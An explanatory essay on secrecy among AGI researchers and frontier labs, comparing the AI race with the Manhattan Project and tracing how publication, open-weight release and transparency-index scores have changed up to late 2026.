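# Secrecy among AGI researchers and the comparison of the AI race with the Manhattan Project

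## What was the Manhattan Project, and what is the race to general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) means an AI system at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build one, and they keep much of what they learn secret, partly for profit. Some researchers also withhold ideas that they think are dangerous or that a hostile government might use. People who write about this race often compare it with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

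### The bomb project

The project began out of fear of Germany, where scientists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in December 1938. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a fission chain reaction could power a weapon. In August 1939 he wrote a letter warning President Franklin D. Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. According to the US Department of Energy, the letter noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying it. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* recounts that Roosevelt responded with an advisory committee, which first met that October.

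Large-scale work began only after the United States had entered the war. Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942 and final approval in December. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge, and on 13 August 1942 the War Department named the responsible unit the Manhattan Engineer District. The American Institute of Physics' *Manhattan Project records* distinguishes the "District", which was the Army unit, from the "Project", which also included the science, the strategy and the delivery of the bomb. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer whose earlier work included building the Pentagon, was appointed to command the project on 17 September, according to a history held by OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific reports.

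Physicists saw two routes to a bomb. One used uranium-235, a form of uranium that makes up less than one per cent of the natural metal, and the other used plutonium, a newly discovered element that a nuclear reactor could produce. Nobody had proved either process, so the Army paid for both. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium by three different methods at once, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico that designed the weapons. The project did not have enough material for the first bombs until mid-1945.

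Germany had already surrendered when the scientists tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The National Park Service estimates that the bombings had killed more than 200,000 people by the end of that year. In 1946 a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over, and the project ended.

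The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion at the time, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Early estimates were far too low. One was $148 million for the first three years. Vannevar Bush, who won Roosevelt's approval for the larger effort, guessed $400 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In its most expensive year, the project took 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and 1% of federal spending. The Congressional Research Service dates that peak to 1946, which appears to be a mistake. According to monthly figures from the official history, which the Service also used, spending was $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946.

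Employment on the Manhattan Project, like spending, peaked in 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that 125,310 people were working on it in June of that year, up from almost nobody 22 months earlier. Turnover was high (about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left every month), and Wellerstein estimates that half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the project at some point during the war. Very few of them knew what they were making.

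Most of those people built and ran factories. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes 63% of the spending to Oak Ridge, 21% to Hanford, and 4% to Los Alamos, the site that dominates popular accounts. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more a matter of industrial production than of research. Oppenheimer took a similar view in 1945, telling Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Germany had barely begun the race that Szilard and Einstein feared. Its physicists were not hopelessly behind in theory, but it failed because it never came close to turning that theory into an industry.

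### How a modern AI model is made

Some definitions of AGI require at least human-level ability in every cognitive domain, while looser ones require it in nearly all. Levin and Maas (2020) use the strict definition in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a paper on how to tell when a huge state effort could achieve AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Levin and Maas give two reasons why it might soon follow AGI. A machine with human-level understanding would still have a computer's speed and memory, so it would outperform people in many areas from the start. It might also improve its own design, with each version helping to build a better one.

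Organisations that train the most capable models of their time are called frontier labs. Each model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training starts with weights that are more or less random. A program shows the model a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the real word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After an enormous number of these steps, the model can write, translate and program. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it passes a test, and the program adjusts the weights to make success more likely next time.

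All of this takes computing power, data and methods. The computing power comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The data consists of text, images, computer code and practice tasks. The methods are the design of the model, the mixture of the data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks that save computing power or improve the result.

These ingredients differ in how easily a lab can hide them. A data centre is hard to conceal because it is large and draws a great deal of electricity, but outsiders may not know how much of its capacity was used for a particular model. In data published in May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It gave no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed American models. A lab can keep its data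 private by not publishing them. The weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it has the finished model without paying to train it.

Methods are harder to keep secret, because researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. An unpublished method that makes training or using a model cheaper or better is called an algorithmic secret, and labs guard such secrets even from readers of their safety assessments. A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions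 as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". The redacted material may not all be methods, but labs keep methods secret for the same reason.

### Who is racing in December 2026

Three American labs lead the race: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, and that Gemini 4 Argon had brought Google closer to the front than it had been since February. The order changes every few weeks. By 3 December a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was ahead on a different index. Meta and xAI are also competing in the United States, and the main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai.

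Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning that customers use them through a website or a programming interface and the weights stay on the company's machines. Chinese developers more often publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. But Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon have each released open weights.

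In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the lag of each leading open model from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. By this measure, on 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January.

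Open models seem to lag further behind in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October, and the British government's AI testing institute had found four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The general figures may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot see in advance, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The same analysis cautions that private tests could overstate the gap, because outside companies that host the open models may run them badly, which would lower their scores. A lag of three to seven months seems a fair estimate for December 2026, though the lower end rests mostly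 on public tests.

These figures all compare models that the public can use, but the labs have better internal models, which they have built and may be using for their own work but have not released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, which many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release. The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Mills reports that even the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

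Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (2026) gives one rough measurement of this hidden lead. It uses a METR chart of Anthropic's models to compare, day by day, what most of the company's employees could use with what the public could use. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on the chart's capability index. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow, because releasing a model takes safety filters, legal work and extra training for ordinary customers' needs, which all slow a lab's own research. If progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of weeks will also mean a larger gap in capability. This forecast is based on incentives, and the labs could choose otherwise. For now, the gap between a Chinese open-weight model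 and the best model inside an American lab is larger than any of the published lags, but outsiders cannot say with confidence by how much.

### Three claims in one comparison

People who call AI "the new Manhattan Project" may be making any of three claims, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one.

- **The danger claim:** AI is as dangerous as the atomic bomb.
- **The race claim:** rivals are building AI in a race like the one that produced the bomb.
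- **The project claim:** a government should build AI through a similar project.

The claim that general AI is dangerous is about the technology itself. If it is true, it would hold even if only one careful lab were building general AI.

The claim that there is a race to general AI is about its developers and what they believe about each other. Levin and Maas describe the belief that drives the race, which is that the first country to have AGI might gain economic, scientific and military advantages large enough to dominate the rest. The wartime history shows why such beliefs should be kept separate from the facts. Fear of a German bomb started the American programme, but Germany never came close to producing one. In AI, the competitors are real and only months apart on public tests.

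The project claim is a proposal that does not follow from the other two claims. People who think AI is as dangerous as the bomb may conclude that nobody should build it, while those who see a race may prefer a treaty or think private companies are more likely to win.

It is also unclear how closely a project would have to resemble the Manhattan Project to count as "similar." Levin and Maas require massive funding and strategic urgency but not a remote laboratory, and they allow for secret state support of private companies at scattered sites. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power an American national project could buy, but did not specify how secret the project would be or how much it would rely on private firms. The Congressional Research Service faced a related question in 2009, when it considered whether the Manhattan Project was a good model for energy research. Congress could match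 the funding, but the Manhattan Project also had a single clear goal, and the government was its customer.

Money helps only once engineers know what to spend it on. Levin and Maas point out that if the United States had devoted 40% of its GDP to the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody could yet have divided the problem into parts for separate teams to solve. Physicists could do this by 1942. Levin and Maas use the term "runway" for the corresponding period in AGI, when the route is clear enough for a crash programme to work. In 2020 they thought the field had most likely not reached it.

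## Why do AI researchers keep ideas to themselves?

AI researchers may keep an idea to themselves because they want the profit or the credit, think the idea is dangerous, fear that a hostile government will use it, or expect embarrassment or a lawsuit if they publish. But publishing builds a reputation, attracts colleagues and lets other people find mistakes, and many researchers believe that science should be open. People were already arguing about most of this in the 2000s and early 2010s, when those trying to build general AI were a small fringe with little money and little to hide except ideas.

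### The early AGI groups

The group best known for secrecy was the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. The change gave the institute a safety reason to keep designs secret, since it now expected most of them to be disastrous rather than expecting any powerful AI to be kind.

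In early 2013 the institute's staff were deciding case by case what to publish, and a few of them, including Yudkowsky, were about to meet to discuss one particular result. The staff discussed low-risk questions openly. They did not expect their own work to be ahead of other projects, and they hoped to influence the researchers who would be ahead.

Critics on LessWrong suspected that "dangerous knowledge" was the institute's excuse for having published so little. They argued that if AGI was feasible at all, the institute would almost certainly not build it first, so it should share its safety work with the people who might. Hiding a discovery, in their view, would only delay it until someone else made it. One reply was that this delay could last many years if few people were working in the field. In a crowded field it would be shorter, and a researcher may do better to reveal the idea and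 start a debate about its risks. By that reasoning, the case for secrecy was stronger in 2013 than it is now, although a critic asked how likely a dangerous breakthrough was in a field that so few people cared about.

Some people in AGI circles worried that foreign governments would send spies, or worse, after anyone close to building a machine that could overturn every existing power. They pointed to nuclear espionage and the heavy security around military technology. A sceptic replied that even the nuclear chain reaction became a secret only because Leo Szilard saw the danger and had his patent on it classified. A spy agency would also have to believe both that AGI was possible and that a tiny institute could build it.

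*Self-improving AGI* (2011), an essay on LessWrong, proposed a "semi-covert" international effort that would describe its product as roughly human-level. Its author thought that most people would never consent to a self-improving AI, and that countries left out of the project might turn violent. A reader objected that errors survive longer when fewer people look at the code, which is why cryptographers assume that an unpublished system is insecure. Another objection was that a secret team that found a dangerous approach would be unlikely to warn the others. The essay's author accepted both objections and added that the backlash after a leak would be fatal to the project.

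Other critics thought that the fear of theft was itself a bad sign. The mathematical physicist John Baez's "Crackpot Index", a joke checklist for scoring bad theories, includes points for it. People with untested theories tend to overestimate how much anyone else wants them. The critic who brought up the index on LessWrong wanted AGI groups to weigh the danger of theft against the danger that isolation would slow their work. Someone replied that the point held for ordinary start-ups but not for a technology this powerful. Both can be right, since a government might well want to steal a working AGI but have no interest in the early notes of a group that thinks it can build one.

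### Profit and the value of a single insight

Whether an idea is worth hiding depends partly on what general AI turns out to require. Ben Goertzel, one of the people behind the open-source AGI project OpenCog, made this point in *Transparent AGI* (2016) while defending open development, and credited it to his colleague Bill Hibbard. If some fairly simple design gives anyone who "knows the trick" far better results than everything before it, there is a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, as long as one trusts the people who know it. If AGI instead emerges from many components doing different jobs, any single secret is worth less. Secrets are also harder to keep, because the work takes years and employees change companies in the meantime. Outsiders have more to contribute too, since academics and hobbyists will look after parts that don't matter to any company's business.

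Goertzel mainly objected that advocates of secrecy treat the finished AI as fixed and ask only who should control it. He conceded that any particular AGI might be safer with a small, well-chosen group. But although he said he had no conclusive argument, he strongly suspected that open development would produce a sounder system, because a more varied group would work on it and no commercial goal would lead them to overlook certain risks.

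Readers of the post were more worried about money. One thought that big companies would not need to buy out the idealists, because they could copy what the idealists published. Goertzel replied that a group with a real breakthrough could raise money elsewhere, including from governments. Another reader doubted that a government would pay for work that rival governments could copy for free. That doubt has held up fairly well. Modern models depend on many separate methods, as Goertzel expected, but closed labs have kept the lead. His example of a well-funded open project was OpenAI, whose best models are now closed.

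Many AI researchers still believe in a key insight. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, now runs Safe Superintelligence. The company has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), and little else is known about it. When Patel asked in that interview how a machine might learn as quickly and robustly as a person, Sutskever replied that he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them". He thought that human learning pointed to "some machine learning principle", and said only that "circumstances" made it hard to discuss in detail.

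He did not name the circumstances, but other parts of the interview suggest a commercial reason. Sutskever said that there are now more companies than ideas, and that no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips, which he said equal perhaps two current ones. If a good idea takes so little computing power to test, a competitor who hears of it can test it too. The sceptical essay *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* stressed that he had declined to answer on the essential point, whether and how computers will be able to learn as people do. We can't tell from his silence whether he knows something important or only has a hunch.

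*Attention and Money Is All You Need* (Akcigit et al., 2026) tracks AI researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry. On average they wrote 65% fewer papers a year afterwards and filed 530% more patents, and their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Secrecy probably explains some of the drop in papers, but the researchers may also have written less because they were building products instead. The rise in patents also makes these figures weaker evidence of secrecy, since a patent makes the invention public.

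### Ideas that might be dangerous

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. The usual examples are instructions for making a weapon, but in AI the worry extends to safety research, because an insight into how to control a system may also help someone build a stronger one. In November 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to dangerous research that its reporters had seen.

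Nate Soares (2018) explained MIRI's reasoning in *2018 Update*. The institute was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and Soares compared two kinds of result it might produce. One was like interval arithmetic, a method of calculating with upper and lower bounds that makes answers more trustworthy but no faster to compute. He thought MIRI should publish a result like that as widely as possible. The other was like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but led researchers to the machine learning that can. Publishing an insight of that kind could speed up dangerous AI. Because nobody can tell at the start which kind they have, Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

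The argument is weaker if AGI is close, because a new theory would not have time to contribute to more capable systems. Soares acknowledged this but did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

MIRI also had reasons that were less about danger. Its researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The new policy let them share ideas with colleagues first and consider the effects of wider release later. It also spared them the work of writing up half-formed thoughts and defending them to strangers. This may well have helped, but the evidence is the researchers' own impression of their productivity. Soares also expected substantial drawbacks, because the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess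 researchers, get scientific feedback, speed up other people's work and raise money.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project was meant to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than today's trained networks. He could not say whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default, although it had published some theoretical work, including Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a new way of modelling agents. By the end of 2023 MIRI was putting policy and public communication ahead of research, and calling for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

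None of this shows that secrecy caused the failure. Most ambitious research fails, and MIRI called the work "blue sky" from the start. But keeping the technical details private made the failure less useful, because outsiders could not help work out which of Soares's three explanations was right, and other researchers could not learn which paths to avoid. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists lost progress among the risks of a closed research culture, along with siloing, in which individual workers lose sight of the overall goal.

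Soares still thought that research into more powerful AI should stay private. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, posting as So8res, he praised DeepMind for what looked like a deliberate effort to avoid hype, and praised it and other labs for apparently holding back research. He was sad that DeepMind had published Chinchilla, its work on how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more training data. He thought that nobody should be doing such research yet, but advised those who insisted on it to work at places that could keep it private. Soares made clear that he was inferring DeepMind's motives from the outside. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is hiding a method because it is dangerous or to keep it from competitors.

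### Secrets that outsiders cannot check

When someone claims to hold a dangerous secret, the secrecy prevents others from finding out whether they are telling the truth, mistaken or lying. This matters most when the claim brings in money or influence. Some of MIRI's critics complained that nobody could check its work and that from the outside it looked like "a lot of nothing". Defenders replied that Yudkowsky's public writing had already shown real insight into alignment, and that donors had in effect given him tenure because of it. They said that if some ideas really are too dangerous to share, this is the next best way to fund the people working on them.

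One suggested compromise was to fund researchers who work in private but not defer to them. A donor can reasonably bet that a researcher will do good private work and still refuse to accept conclusions that depend on it. This is sound in principle but hard to put into practice, because people tend to trust those whom respected donors support.

Outsiders can also ask for indirect evidence. The researcher could demonstrate what the secret makes possible, show it to an expert who agrees to keep it private, or publish other work that is impressive in the same way. Without such evidence, it is sensible to start from disbelief, because many people in AI say they have important secrets and hardly any of them can have one that leads to AGI. When the stakes are high, an expert's report is the most informative option, but the public still has to trust the expert. METR's review of Anthropic also shows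 how much of the underlying evidence a lab may want to remove.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. At the most open level, researchers release their code, evaluation methods, overall results and whatever data the law allows. The more restricted levels are meant to let others check the evidence for a claim without learning anything that would help them misuse a model or copy a product. The strictest requirements apply only to claims that will inform decisions about deployment or governance, so exploratory work carries little extra burden. Outsiders would still need to trust the labs, but labs would at least have to say which evidence they were withholding.

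### Embarrassment and lawsuits

Secrecy can also protect people from criticism. MIRI's researchers, for example, were relieved that they didn't have to defend half-formed ideas. Secrecy is more serious when a company hides faults in its product, or when outsiders who find the faults are afraid to report them.

Computer security had this argument earlier. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that companies' terms of service still often forbid researchers to examine their systems, and that people who report flaws still face legal threats and attacks on their reputations. AI developers have also targeted researchers, and some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. The paper proposes a clear disclosure procedure that would protect private information and let researchers know what to expect. It also warns that ignoring outside researchers does not stop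 them.

### Reasons to publish

The main practical argument for openness is that outsiders can check the work. Patel argued to Sutskever that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and fixed them. Patel could think of no field where engineers had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. Sutskever saw merit in working privately, because it would spare his company the trade-offs of a competitive market. But he also thought that the world needs to see powerful AI to understand it, because reading an essay about such a system is nothing like watching it work. He said that even a company that aimed straight for superintelligence would release it gradually.

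Researchers also publish to advance their careers. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) points out that anyone who delays or withholds a paper for safety reasons gives up reputation and the chance of follow-up work. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm over the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Firms therefore use open publication to find researchers whose later work they keep private. Those who moved published less afterwards, so the public gets about 1,000 fewer AI papers a year and 2,000 fewer papers in the rest of computer science.

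The wish to be first can lead a company to hide a method, but it can also lead an academic to publish before someone else does. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes machine-learning researchers posting papers online without waiting for a journal, partly to avoid losing credit to a rival. It also reports that some safety researchers write few papers because they think AGI is only a couple of years away and writing takes too long. Their ideas can stay within a small circle even though nobody has decided to keep them secret.

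Many researchers also believe in openness as a principle, but it does not settle every case. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) found a conflict within the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One of its principles calls for AI research to "remain open and accessible to all", while another advises restricting access to a system when its misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety.

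Researchers have tended to favor both openness and caution. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people with papers at two top machine-learning conferences. They found that 59% agreed institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of a piece of work before publishing it. While 84% said researchers must always share a general description of the method, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

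The survey dates from the autumn of 2019, when OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. Only 17% of those contacted took part. The sample consisted of people who publish, and academics were more likely to reply, so the survey probably overstates support for openness in the field as a whole. It still gives a useful baseline for 2019, when most researchers thought that a lab could reasonably keep a trained model to itself but had to explain how it worked. The leading American labs now usually keep their best models closed and many of their methods secret.

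## How much do the leading AI labs still publish?

The leading American labs still publish a good deal about their models' capabilities and safety, but very little about how they build them. Ten years ago, most of these labs published that too.

### From the transformer to GPT-4

*Attention Is All You Need*, published by eight Google researchers in 2017, introduced the transformer. The paper described the design, the training data and the hardware (the largest version trained for three and a half days on eight chips), and the researchers put code online. Other teams could rebuild the system from this material, and OpenAI based its GPT models on the transformer.

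This was normal at the time. Albergotti (2024) writes in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that for about a decade, technology companies hired academics by offering them higher pay and the freedom to keep publishing, and universities then built on the papers.

When OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015, it announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. But in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote privately to his co-founder Elon Musk that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March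 2024 in response to a lawsuit from Musk.

The first well-known case of withholding came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released only a small version at first. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had published the design while withholding the largest set of weights, and two researchers from Brown University built their own model of the same size before the full release.

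OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3 (2020) and sold access to the model instead. The GPT-3 paper still gave the model's size (175 billion weights, also called parameters) and a breakdown of the training data. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 included test results and a long discussion of risks, but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Most of the researchers in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues would have expected at least a general description of the method.

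By February 2024 Google was also revealing little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but, for competitive reasons, withhold findings about capabilities. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive "looked at me like I was crazy".

### DeepMind's embargo and Carlini's departure

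In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as protecting a technical lead. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for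 general use now."

According to Nolan's (2026) summary in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. That reply does not contradict anything the researchers had described. Six months is not long for an academic journal, but it is about as long as the best closed models' entire lead over the best open ones.

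A month before the newspaper's report, Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind over its approach to publication. Carlini looks for security flaws in machine-learning systems, and had spent seven years at DeepMind and at Google Brain, the Google lab that merged into it. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he believes research on such flaws should be open by default, and that papers should be written for scientists, without promotional gloss or legal hedging. He said that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs and that getting a paper approved had become considerably harder. He had appeared to outsiders to be publishing as usual, he wrote, only because he forced papers through "regardless of what the rules say". He chose not to describe particular disputes, so readers cannot judge whether DeepMind had good reasons in any of them.

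Carlini moved to Anthropic because he thought it had a better policy on what to publish. As he understood the company's view, training the best models and designing products are important, but "that isn't research, and so it's not published". Anthropic treats safety work as research and publishes it, because everyone needs safety and nobody yet knows how to achieve it. Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people there before joining, and admitted that he might have received assurances that other researchers would not get. The distinction is useful, but the company decides which category a finding belongs to, and some findings, as MIRI had worried, belong to both.

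DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have made it less attractive to staff, according to researchers at the data company Zeki. They found that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Current and former employees also told Nolan about low morale, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which also keeps its capabilities research private. Freedom to publish can't be the main reason for most of these moves, though it clearly was for Carlini.

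### Open weights at Meta and in China

Meta was the exception among the big American companies in 2024. It published its research and let almost anyone use the weights of its Llama models, and in July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued publicly that open-source AI was the way forward. By July 2025 he was more cautious, writing in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

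Meta released the first Muse Spark, part of its next family of models, in April 2026 without its weights. It partly reversed course in August by opening a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that, in early September, the company planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided about the stronger version 1.3, which it had just launched.

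Meta released the large open model on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, which two powerful desktop computers can run together. Its licence limits commercial use, but many developers can use it free of charge. Meta gave it extra safety training because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Amazon's Ergo has since overtaken it as the best American open model. Meta has returned to open weights but has not promised to open its best model each time.

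Chinese labs have gone further, publishing methods as well as weights. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gave the model's size (671 billion parameters), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and the computing time (about 2.8 million chip-hours). It also explained many of the techniques that made training cheap. OpenAI had left nearly all the equivalent information out of its GPT-4 report. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, along with a paper on the reinforcement learning used to train it. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have published similar reports with their open models.

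This has helped Chinese models spread. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. The figures leave out people who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate the Chinese share of all AI use.

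Even the open labs withhold some information. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads a Chinese model therefore cannot rebuild it from scratch. A few developers do publish everything. For example, a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code for a national model, but it is not a frontier model.

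### Measuring the change

Much of this change would not show up in a count of papers. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies still published many AI papers, but the papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. Carlini's publication record also didn't show the trouble behind it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023, scores each company on what it has disclosed about its best-known model. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, such as whether the developer has revealed how much computing power the final training run used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the indicators into 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on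 how people use it. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and settled their disagreements, and each company could then contest its score.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

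The averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and much of the improvement came from information first disclosed in those reports. They rewrote the test for 2025. Of its indicators, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and several of the revised ones were stricter, so a company could have lost points while still disclosing everything it had before.

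Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was one of the highest. Of the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second-to-last in 2025. Changes to the test cannot easily explain this reversal, because every company faced the same questions. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The latest edition covers the leading models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so it does not measure what the labs publish now.

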